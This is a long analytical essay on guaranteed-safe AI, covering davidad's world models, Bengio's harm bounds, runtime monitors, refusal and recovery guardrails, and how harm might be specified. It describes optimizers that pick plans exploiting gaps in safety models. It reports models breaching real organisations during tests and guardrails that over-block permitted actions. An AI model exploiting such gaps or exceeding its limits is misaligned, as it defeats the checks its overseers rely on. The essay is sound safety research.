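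Their stronger argument is that a proof covers only the modelled worlds, and an AI that searches for the best policy that passes will tend to find the places where the model and reality differ. Suppose the AI on the electricity grid can choose among a million battery plans, all of which pass the safety check. A hundred of them are dangerous because they discharge so many batteries at once that they overheat a transformer the model leaves out. A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. But if the dangerous plans are also the most profitable, because they discharge the batteries when the price peaks, an AI that maximizes profit will choose one of them every time. It doesn't need a hidden goal to do this, and a better optimizer does it more reliably.

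*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on learned models, also reports that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey distinguishes this from ordinary change in the environment. A data set may contain many observations of a place but hardly any of what happens when a robot takes a particular action there. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never seen drive through it.

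This also affects the lower bound of (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> that Dalrymple and colleagues give for safety over n steps, because ε has to be the model's error rate under the policy that is actually run. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, measured on past data, gives a bound of about 90% over 1,000 steps. If the chosen policy leads to situations where the model is wrong once in 100 steps, the bound is about 0.004%.

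### Bengio's bounds without the true theory

Bengio and colleagues state that their harm bounds need the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the prior is 0, the lower bound on the theory's posterior, δ times the prior, is also 0. The cut-off α would have to be smaller than that, so designers could not set up the rule. The proof covers only the theory that generates the observations, so the posterior of a nearly right theory has no such lower bound and can fall towards zero.

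For independent draws from a fixed source, the paper includes a remark on what happens instead. The posterior gathers on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Relative entropy is the average, over observations from the true source, of

log (true probability of the observation / probability under the theory)

so it measures how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth would. Suppose that 70% of water samples really test clean, while one theory on the list predicts 80% and the other predicts 50%. The relative entropy is about 0.028 for the 80% theory and 0.082 for the 50% theory. After a hundred samples, even odds have typically become about 220 to 1 in favour of the 80% theory. The AI is then almost certain of something false.

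The theory closest to the truth in relative entropy can still be badly wrong about harm, because relative entropy counts only errors about the observations. Suppose the unlisted bacterium theory is true, so the chance of harm is 0.9. Of the listed theories, the 80% theory predicts the test results best, but it puts the chance of harm at 0.001. More samples of the same kind only strengthen it. Bengio and colleagues' remark is about which theories come to be favoured, and they don't extend it to the harm bound. If someone did, the bound would limit the chance of harm that the closest theory predicts, which here is 0.001.

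In theory, Bengio's starting collection of worlds includes the real one, because it covers any world that a computer program can describe. But in practice, the AI can only use the theories that its neural network generates.

### Why a missing theory is worse than a false one

Bengio sorts the mistakes of such a network into three kinds. In one kind, the network has the right theories but gets their probabilities slightly wrong, for instance by giving the leading theory 0.012 instead of 0.01. Developers can estimate these inaccuracies from the training error and leave a margin for them.

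It may also give weight to a false theory, such as that the additive makes kettles explode. The guardrail can then block a good action needlessly, but it still considers the true theory. The mistake is also easy to find, because the network produces the false theory itself. Developers can sample the theory from the network, compare it with the data and train the network to stop producing it.

The dangerous mistake is to miss a theory that deserves a high probability. Suppose the network gives the lead theory a probability of one in a million when the correct figure is one in a hundred. The guardrail then confidently approves the additive. Drawing theories from the network doesn't reveal the mistake, because the lead theory comes up only about once in a million draws.

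Bengio therefore wants to draw theories from a second, more exploratory generator too. He also wants the AI to keep searching when a decision is difficult, much as the Go program AlphaGo refines its first guess by trying out continuations. He argues that with enough computing power, the training errors could in principle go to zero. Until then, a longer search is more likely to find a missing theory, but nobody can tell when it has found them all.

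The source of the theories also matters. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter defended Bengio's approach by pointing to familiar failures of ordinary networks, such as one that was supposed to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. Several patterns fitted the data, and the network learned only one of them. A critic replied that if the prior is the one implicit in neural networks, the posterior will contain many networks that have all learned the same pattern. The critic seems right on this point, because a Bayesian method can keep only the alternatives that its prior generates.

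Bengio's original plan gave some protection against an AI deliberately exploiting a gap in the set of modelled worlds. It used the same probabilities to propose actions and to reject them, so the AI could not plan with a theory that its guardrail had missed. The AI could still accidentally cause harm that the missing theory would have predicted. The protection disappears if the guardrail supervises another developer's agent, which is the use LawZero now has in mind, because that agent might know things that the guardrail doesn't.

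### Every theory that people have written down

Bengio's most concrete remedy is to make sure the AI considers the theories in the scientific literature. These have an advantage under a prior that favours short descriptions, because the AI can refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. In a catalogue of 100 million papers, 27 bits are enough to identify any entry, which gives it a prior of about 1 in 134 million. A new theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down gets a prior of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. If developers could also translate between ordinary language and the AI's language for theories, they might be able to confirm that no published theory was missing. Any remaining gaps would then be "only for theories that humans also miss", as Bengio puts it.

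This would be useful, because the guardrail would take into account any plausible published reason to think that the additive dissolves lead, and no human committee reads that widely. But people have failed to foresee many dangers. Manufacturers began to put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that these gases destroy the ozone layer only in 1974, so an AI that had read everything in print in 1960 could have approved them.

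It may also be possible to infer a danger only by combining several papers. Bengio includes such combinations among the theories that a human could conceive, and their priors are still reasonably high, since specifying three entries from the catalogue takes 81 bits, plus whatever is needed to describe how they fit together. But there are about 10<sup>24</sup> ways to pick three entries in order, so nobody can check each combination to confirm that the network has considered it. The remedy is also weakest for the actions that people would most like a very capable AI to take, because nobody has tried or written about them.

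### What davidad's model would have to contain

Davidad's plan faces the same problem. It relies on his Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that people can build and understand a world model accurate enough for the plan to work. Kolly and Segerie argue that the model only needs to cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. In their view, it doesn't need a unified theory of physics, because an AI that has passed the check will be too cautious to interfere with risky experiments, such as those at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

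The argument works only if the model marks where its predictions may fail. If the model allows any result from an exotic experiment, no policy that runs the experiment can pass the safety check. If it applies ordinary chemistry there, the experiment looks harmless and passes. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, accepts a related limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She intends the approach for AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

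Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that most of the modelling work lies at scales above quantum chemistry. Each scale needs its own theory, since no computer can simulate even a room molecule by molecule. They don't know how much of the biosphere and human civilization the model would have to include, and much of what people know is not in a form that a computer can run. The modelling language would have to unite at least seven kinds of mathematical model, from stochastic differential equations to probabilistic logic programs, and the experts who check the result would have to understand it. In favour of the plan, they estimate that the AI assistants would have to go through about two million papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and they compare the task to writing a very realistic video game. That comparison is too generous, because players tolerate a flight simulator's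 mistakes and don't search for ones they could exploit in a real aeroplane.

Credal sets help with part of this, because they let a model include events that nobody can give a probability, such as a crash in share prices. But Kolly and Segerie admit that credal sets do nothing about unknown unknowns.

That admission is slightly too broad, because an unforeseen cause can still act through a quantity that the model contains. If the grid model allows demand to take any value up to the capacity of the cables, it covers a surge from a heatwave, a football final or something that nobody has imagined. It doesn't cover the overheating transformer, because it doesn't include the transformer's temperature. So a wide credal set can protect against causes that nobody foresaw, but only if they act through quantities that someone thought to include in the model.

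### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anybody can build good enough models of the threats that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

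He also points out that no manufacturer of self-driving cars can prove that its cars won't crash, even though lives and a great deal of money depend on them.

Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that determining precisely whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. A simulation also has to start from measurements, and a multi-year Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

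A correct proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in use matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no back door. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the system with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but acknowledges that people would then have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects that someone would have to keep inspecting it.

A commenter on the essay objected that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the guaranteed safe AI paper makes, since showing that a DNA synthesizer cannot produce certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Ammann similarly objects that Dickson allows only for certainty or a rough estimate, when a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance that a component overheats. Both corrections are fair, though Dickson is not alone in his reading. Hatfield-Dodds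 (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but also thinks that many papers promise too much. And a 1% limit depends on the model just as a proof of certainty does, so neither can be relied on if the model omits the transformer.

### Allowing more than can happen

Ammann's main reply is overapproximation, which means using a model that allows more than can occur. Such a model can be vague as long as it is true. If it allows any temperature below 50 degrees, it is true whether the real figure is 20 or 45, and a policy that is safe at every temperature below 50 is safe in either case. For the same reason, modellers don't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, only limits that the real conditions fall within.

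If an overapproximation contains the true behaviour, any policy that passes the check is safe, however hard the AI searched for it. This fully answers the argument about search, and no other reply does. But the modellers have to be right everywhere, because a search will find any place where they are wrong.

Ammann applies the idea to Dickson's virus. She argues that modelling a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, rather than a whole body, is enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. One would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the virus could get in. The virus passes the test if no pair lets it in. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

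This greatly reduces the work, but the test is sound only if every route into a cell depends on one viral protein meeting one surface protein. Dengue virus can also enter some immune cells with the help of antibodies attached to it, a route that a test of pairs leaves out. Dengue would fail the test anyway, but a designed virus that used this route might pass. A virus that passes could also still destroy crops. Calling the model sound is therefore a claim about biology, which people have to support with experiments because no proof inside the model can support it.

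The reply is convincing where the science is old and well tested. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't grow chaotically, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or where the outcome depends on what individual people do and their differences don't average out. A commenter on her reply asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her limits suggest that one wouldn't try. That is sensible, but it gives up davidad's original aim, because a policy powerful enough to end the acute risk period would have to deal with people.

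### Modelling only what the specification needs

A model also doesn't have to describe everything. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but representing it with three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. As she notes, nobody had proved a limit on the error this introduced. Beating most people also only shows that the robot plays well on average, and an opponent who knew which shots were modelled badly would play those.

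The online discussion of the guaranteed safe AI paper was mainly about how far the world model can be simplified in this way. One critic argued that the model would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI it checks. Suppose the AI writes software, some of which may contain a security flaw that nobody has seen before. If the model can't tell flawed code from sound code, caution requires it to treat all the code as dangerous, so no code ever runs.

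The commenter on the other side replied that the model only has to predict the quantities in the specification, for the outputs that the AI can produce. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users, and engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. A detailed model of the human body could rule out harmful drugs even if the AI that designs them has information about many other things. The critic was not persuaded, because anything in the world may affect the quantities in the specification.

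Which of them is right depends mostly on what the AI can do. A controller that can only charge and discharge a battery has few ways to affect a blackout, and engineers can hope to list them. An AI that can write any program or send any message has far too many ways to list. Restricting the AI's outputs therefore strengthens the guarantee as much as improving the model does. But the guarantee then assumes that the restriction holds in the real environment, which may be false. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

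Ammann suggests a stricter limit for an AI that might hide something in its answers. The verifier would require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would influence the world through at most one bit. If this is too strict, developers could allow a choice among, say, 1,024 answers, which is ten bits. This is a good defence against an AI that would pick, from all the plans that pass, the one that exploits a gap in the model. It doesn't help if the question itself selects a plan that exploits the gap. For example, the only correct answer to a request for the most profitable battery plan that passes may be to discharge everything at once.

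### Checking the model while the AI runs

If nobody can be sure beforehand that the model is right, a runtime monitor with a backup policy offers some protection, and Ammann relies on one. How much it helps depends on what can be observed. Suppose the model puts the risk of a transformer fire at one in a million per day, and the real figure is one in a thousand. A monitor that only detects fires has about a 90% chance of detecting nothing in the first hundred days, and it can't give a warning before a fire starts. A thermometer on the transformer could give an earlier warning, but someone would have to think of monitoring the transformer in advance.

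Delgrange proposes to react to missing data before anything goes wrong. The system would keep estimating how far its model can be trusted in each region, and the verifier would mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified because the robot has hardly ever been there. This answers the argument about search more directly than a monitor does, because it closes off the places where an optimizer is most likely to find an error. A related technique, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. Delgrange reports that current versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments, and presents the scheme as a research agenda. The scheme also requires the system to recognise what is unfamiliar, and it could miss a change such as forklifts taking a new route through a corridor that looks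 the same as it did in training.

Wang and colleagues caution that an experiment in which a monitor detects an anomaly doesn't show that the system would recover in time. They add that a safeguard that copes with random faults may still fail against an opponent who adapts to it.

### Learning from theories that are only partly right

Bengio's critics and defenders agree that no AI will hold a complete and correct theory of the world, but it may not need one. The commenter who defended him compared the problem to guessing the layout of a building picked at random from anywhere on earth. Any particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Bengio and colleagues would like to derive harm bounds from partial theories of this kind, though they list doing so as an open problem. Such bounds might remove the need to give a positive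 prior to one model that gets everything right.

The most developed mathematics for partial theories is infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, from which davidad took some of his ideas about credal sets. Here a hypothesis H is a set of possible environments instead of a single one. It might fix that demand on the grid peaks at six every evening and leave the wind entirely open. The value of the hypothesis is what the best policy can secure against the worst environment in the set:

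V(H) = max over π of min over μ in H of E<sub>π,μ</sub>[u]

where π is a policy, μ an environment and u the agent's utility. An ordinary Bayesian agent's guarantee would require a correct theory of the wind somewhere on its list. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only one hypothesis that contains the real environment. If the agent can learn the hypotheses on its list at all, then in the long run it does at least about as well as V(H), as though somebody had told it that H was true. Suppose that a battery which is full by six prevents a blackout on at least 99% of evenings, whatever the wind does. The agent will eventually match that, without ever understanding the wind.

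This does weaken realizability, which explains why davidad found the approach attractive, but some hypothesis on the list still has to be true. The modellers can always add one that allows anything to happen. It will certainly be true, but its value is that of the worst conceivable outcome, so the guarantee is useless. If the hypothesis about the six o'clock peak omits the transformer, it excludes the real environment, and its value guarantees nothing about what will actually happen.

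The theory is also difficult to use. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood the theory. Researchers have since applied a version of it to reinforcement learning.

A deeper limitation is that these guarantees cover only the long run. The agent may do badly while it is still learning which hypothesis holds, and the results generally require that it can recover from its early mistakes. An agent that causes one local blackout while it learns when demand peaks can still satisfy the theorem. But the agent would have to avoid irreversible harms, such as the release of a new pathogen, before it had learned anything, using only what people had put into the set.

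## Does any useful action pass when a single plausible theory can rule it out?

Adding theories to the set of plausible theories makes it more likely to include the true one. But each added theory can block more actions, because Bengio's rule rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a chance of harm. A set large enough to be trusted to include the true theory may therefore rule out every useful action the AI could take.

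Bengio and colleagues put this question first on their list of open problems. They note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions and still fit the data, however much data there is. They ask whether anyone can limit how much such theories hamper the AI.

### A theory that differs from the truth in one place

Bengio and colleagues give no figures for a realistic case, but we can calculate some from their Proposition 4.4, which keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the cut-off α is below δ times its prior. Suppose that the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, which is very short for a theory of the whole world, and that each extra bit halves a theory's prior. With δ = 0.05, α must be below

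0.05 × 2<sup>−100</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>

The disaster twin is a theory identical to the truth except that it predicts disaster if the AI takes its proposed action. Describing this exception may take only 20 more bits, which would give the twin 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about a millionth, of the truth's probability. Nobody has taken this action before, so both theories give the same probability to everything observed so far, and the data cannot change the ratio between them. Once the AI has learned enough to give the truth a probability near 1, the twin has a probability of about 10<sup>−6</sup>. That is more than 10<sup>25</sup> times the cut-off, so the twin is in the set and the guardrail blocks the action. The same argument works for any untried action that takes about 20 bits to specify.

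Learning can even bring the twin into the set. Its probability starts at 2<sup>−120</sup>, which may be too low to qualify, but the twin is certain to qualify once the truth's probability passes about 4 × 10<sup>−26</sup>.

Raising α above one in a million would remove the twin. But Proposition 4.4 would then require the truth to have a prior of at least 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and a 100-bit theory falls short of that by a factor of about 10<sup>25</sup>. The truth might stay in the set anyway, but there would be no proof that it does. In general, if the truth takes L bits and has a probability near 1, a cut-off can keep the guarantee and exclude the twin only if the exception takes more than

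L + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ)

bits. Here that is about 104 bits, so the exception would have to be longer than the whole of the true theory.

Less contrived theories can block actions too. An action has to look safe under every theory in the set, and by a formula in the paper, the set can contain up to about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> theories if the most probable one has a posterior of 0.5 and α is 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>.

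### The same trade-off without uncertainty about the world

A cautious system can block something permitted even when the rules are exact and nobody doubts how the world works. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study a guard that reads a language model's outputs and blocks or passes each one. They call the guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, a guard can be both only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the rules forbid it.

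For some policies, such as a ban on programs that would ever perform a certain action when run, no algorithm can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. A sound guard, which blocks every forbidden output, must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, somebody could add them to the guard as exceptions, and it would then block exactly the forbidden outputs, which no algorithm can do.

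The theorem is less damaging than it may sound. Amer and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum for the average error rate, so the wrongly blocked outputs could all be strings that nobody would want. They also show that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it checks each action of a running program just before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor can keep every program from opening a particular valve, even though no algorithm can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it would try to.

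### Can data or a better prior remove the twin?

More data can help if the guarantee restarts after the data are collected. Cohen and Hutter suggest treating their pessimistic agent's posterior at the end of a long mentor-led period as its new prior. Suppose the true theory's probability has reached 0.9 by then. With δ = 0.05, α only has to be below 0.045. The twin, at about 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, is then excluded, and the action can pass.

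This escapes the dilemma but gives up some of the protection. The data fit the twin as well as the truth, so the twin's low probability comes entirely from the prior, which gives longer descriptions less probability. If the twin were true, the AI would have seen the same data and would approve the disaster. Someone who trusts the prior can reasonably reply that the chance of this is only about one in a million. But that reply weighs theories by their probabilities, and Bengio wanted a rule based on the worst plausible theory because those probabilities may be wrong.

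The data must also be able to raise the true theory's probability to 0.9. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's most probable models eventually agree with the truth about what will happen under the policy the agent follows, but they do not prove this for actions that nobody takes. If two equally simple theories disagree only about an untried action, each can keep half of the probability forever.

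A different prior could penalize theories with odd exceptions more heavily. To preserve the original guarantee, the penalty would have to exceed 104 bits, or odds of more than 10<sup>31</sup> to 1 against the exception. Nobody has evidence for such odds. Some true theories also resemble the twin. A rope that has held a thousand light loads may snap under the first heavy one, and a prior that ruled out sudden changes would rule out the theory that it will. The penalty could apply only to exceptions without a plausible mechanism, such as a disaster on one particular date. But a false theory with a plausible mechanism, such as one in which the water additive reacts with a common pipe sealant, would still block the additive.

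### Asking a person to go first

Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor decide if every option has a worst-case value of zero, so when its set of theories is full of disaster twins, it asks for help instead of doing nothing. If the mentor takes the new action and rewards continue, that result refutes the twin, which predicted that rewards would stop for good.

The agent can then do little beyond what people have shown to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that as the agent becomes more pessimistic, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take falls to zero (if a computer can recognise such actions within the model's time and memory limits). It can still choose among the mentor's actions better than the mentor does. That may be enough to run a power grid, but it is much less useful for davidad's original goal of ending the acute risk period, which would probably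 require actions that no person has tried.

The proofs also don't establish how soon requests to the mentor become rare, only that they eventually do. Cohen and Hutter explain that in a completely general environment, nobody can guarantee a limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, because there may be traps, meaning mistakes that no later action can undo.

They also warn against having the mentor supervise the agent and step in when something looks dangerous. The mentor might not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble on that sequence alone. In their design, the mentor therefore demonstrates actions instead of supervising, and the agent's pessimism keeps it safe. Approving new actions one at a time would bring back the problem of unrecognised danger.

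### Limiting a theory's weight

Under Bengio's rule, a theory that barely qualifies as plausible can block an action as easily as one that is almost certain. A credal set can instead limit how much weight a theory gets. Suppose modellers let the combined probability of an action's disaster twins range from 0 to one in a million. The twins then add at most one in a million to the expected harm, so they cannot by themselves make the action fail a 1% limit.

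Davidad's world model, which uses credal sets, could work this way. Ammann's second version of the Safeguarded AI thesis keeps this aim and asks for a modelling framework that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty.

 

The one-in-a-million figure does not come from the mathematics, however. The modellers have to justify it using what they know about the action. For a harm as serious as human extinction, even one in a million may be too high.

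A narrow task makes the dilemma easier in two ways. First, the true theory can be short. If it takes 10 bits, α only has to be below about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and a twin that takes 20 more bits is excluded once the true theory's probability is near 1. Second, engineers can leave such twins off the list if well-tested science justifies it. The exploding bandit had no such twins, but its guardrail still rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so an AI also needs enough data to eliminate ordinary false theories.

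Most of the possible applications Ammann lists are bounded systems of this kind, such as railway signalling, medical-device controllers and vaccine supply chains, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. The narrower list of theories is safe only if it still includes the true theory.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

A rule that blocks doubtful actions protects people only if blocking is safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), give the example of a self-driving car heading for an obstacle at high speed. If the AI refuses to steer, the car crashes. Amer and colleagues argue similarly that a guardrail that withholds permitted answers may keep people from recognising a danger, finding a remedy or noticing that the policy is faulty.

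Doing nothing also has a disaster twin, a theory identical to the truth except that disaster follows if the AI does not act now. This theory need not take more bits to describe than the other twins. If the guardrail checks doing nothing like any other action, it can block every option. If the guardrail exempts doing nothing, the AI falls back on it without anyone having checked that it is safe.

A fixed limit can also give the wrong result for ordinary risks. Suppose a city's untreated water has a 5% chance of causing an epidemic, and a treatment would lower the chance to 3%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the treatment and leave the city with the 5% risk.

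### Measuring harm against a do-nothing baseline

Davidad's answer is to compare what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it does nothing. In his 2022 plan, this applied only for a fixed period after deployment, while the AI built planetary-scale infrastructure. During that period, its score would depend only on the difference its own actions made. The first Safeguarded AI thesis made the comparison with paired runs of the world model. One example specification in Ammann's 2026 version is an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

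With this baseline, doing nothing always passes, because it adds no harm by definition. A theory that predicts the same disaster whatever the AI does no longer blocks any action. But a useful action's disaster twin still blocks it, because that theory predicts disaster only if the AI takes the action. The AI may therefore still have no useful option.

The method of comparison also matters. Suppose the water treatment prevents an epidemic in 3% of the paired runs and causes one in 1%.

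| Measure | Result for the treatment |
|---|---|
| Change in the overall chance of an epidemic | Falls by 2 percentage points, from 5% to 3% |
| Share of paired runs with an epidemic only if the city uses the treatment | 1% |
| Chance that the treatment would cause an epidemic, given that there would be none without it | 0.01 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05% |

The last measure follows the "causal harm gap" in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). The treatment passes easily on the first measure, but on the other two it exceeds the limit of one in 10,000 that Dalrymple used as an example in 2024. Counting only the harm that the AI adds stops it from endangering some people to help others, but it could also block a vaccine that saves far more people than it injures. Ammann's wording fits either approach, so whoever writes the specification has to choose between them.

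The baseline permits an AI to let preventable harm happen. If a blackout would have happened without the AI, the AI adds no harm by letting it happen, even if it could have prevented it by flipping one switch. Making the AI help takes a separate requirement.

People also have to decide when "doing nothing" begins. If the comparison restarts at every moment, an AI could accelerate a car to 100 km/h and let go of the wheel, and the crash would not count, because once it lets go, doing nothing leads to the same crash. The crash does count if the comparison starts while the car is still in the garage. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to model as time passes. After an AI has run a grid for ten years, nobody knows which power stations and staff the grid would have had without it.

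The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 also uses a baseline, the log-odds of harm if the system withholds its answer. With a threshold of 0.1, an answer may raise the chance of harm from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million, or from 20% to about 21.6%. The same threshold allows a much larger absolute increase when the situation is already dangerous. Withholding an answer can trigger a safe fallback policy, which somebody has to provide.

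### A guardrail that takes over

Pandya and colleagues train a guardrail and a fallback policy together. They treat safety as a problem of control over time, in which an action is acceptable if the system can still avoid failure afterwards. They define the value of a situation z as

V(z) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s<sub>t</sub>)

where π is a policy, s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, and ℓ is the margin of safety. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the AI does its best to stay safe, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The guardrail estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest estimate. It can do this even if every estimate is negative, whereas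 a rule that only blocks actions would leave the car without a driver.

The researchers built their guardrail, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters. They trained it on simulations that showed whether its actions led to failure. In the main test, each system steered a simulated car past obstacles, using a written description of the scene. One comparison system was also given the car's true position, and another learned from an AI judge that rated actions one at a time.

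| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on an AI judge's ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of recoverable actions as unsafe. But it flagged only 56% of the actions that would lead to a crash despite its attempt to recover. It overestimated its ability to rescue the car, which is a serious fault in a component that determines how late it can intervene.

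Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three other language models that drove simulated cars, and compared it with a guardrail that could only refuse actions. The refusal-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation before a crash. The cars it protected reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Adding a recovery policy did not help much, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often detected the danger too late.

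In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, and three smaller models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to tell much from these differences.

In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, but only when it judged the driver's intended action dangerous. The share of safe journeys rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

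The method needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred. ReGuard learns a single safety specification, and changing it requires more training. The experiments also used only one estimate of the state of the world at a time. Control theorists have a worst-case version for several possible states, which would be closer to what davidad and Bengio want, but one of those states could again rule out every action.

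### A small risk taken a million times

Actions that pass still carry some risk. Suppose that each approved action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, independently of the others. After a million actions, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

The result depends heavily on the risks being independent. If all the risk comes from one hidden flaw that would make every action harmful, the total risk stays at one in a million. If exactly one of the million actions is harmful and nobody knows which, the total risk is 100%.

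The δ in Bengio and colleagues' bound does not build up in this way, because it covers the AI's whole lifetime. An AI that takes a million actions therefore pays δ once, but it pays the permitted risk per action a million times. Over n actions, the chance of any harm is at most

δ + n × (limit per action)

To keep this below 2% for a million actions, designers could set δ to 1% and the limit per action to 10<sup>−8</sup>. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% has little effect, since it lowers α only as much as adding 2.3 bits to the description of the truth would. The lower limit per action is far more restrictive, because the chance of harm must now be below one in a hundred million under every theory in the set. The credal set that gave disaster twins a probability of up to one in a million would now block the action as well.

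A proof about a whole policy, which davidad prefers, limits the total risk directly, so the AI can take larger risks where they do the most good and smaller ones elsewhere. A guardrail that checks single actions could do something similar by keeping a running total of the risks it has approved. Once the total reached the limit, the guardrail could approve only actions that add no risk, and only doing nothing is certain to add none under the do-nothing baseline.

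## Can harm be specified well enough for a proof to mean safety?

A proof that an AI will probably meet its safety specification protects people only from the outcomes the specification forbids. Suppose a city forbids any water additive that might kill people. An additive could be proven to meet this condition and still stunt children's development.

The specification davidad wants would rule out catastrophes and perhaps include a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. It wouldn't cover everything that people value, which nobody has written down. According to his Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, people can find conditions of this kind that are enough for humanity to survive. In his analogy, a limit of 80 decibels protects your hearing without any theory of music, even though it forbids some harmless sounds and allows plenty of bad music.

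Davidad places the condition he is looking for, Q, between two others:

everything people would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The arrows mean "implies". Q requires much less than a complete ethics, but anything that satisfies it also keeps humanity alive. Davidad finds it plausible that such a condition exists because a complete ethics requires so much more than human survival does. He also compares Q to law, where clear rules about what is definitely bad have done much to reduce harm, although no legal code captures all of morality.

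But the distance between the two ends doesn't help anyone recognise Q. Doctors know that 80 decibels is safe because they have measured damage to many ears, and nobody can test a condition for human survival in that way. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a comment on davidad's plan, goes further and argues that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure survival, and that following one could lead to a dystopia.

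Harm is easier to specify because davidad needs the condition to hold only for a limited time. One commenter imagined nanobots that take the whole world apart, record how it was and use the recordings in a vast computation. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the computation. A permanent specification would have to settle that question, but a temporary one could forbid such projects and leave the question to later generations.

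### Boundaries and Markov blankets

Davidad hopes to build many of the conditions from the boundaries around people, drawing on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world at each moment into four parts:

- the viscera V, which are the inside of a living system
- the active boundary A, through which the system acts
- the passive boundary P, through which it perceives
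- the environment E, which is everything else

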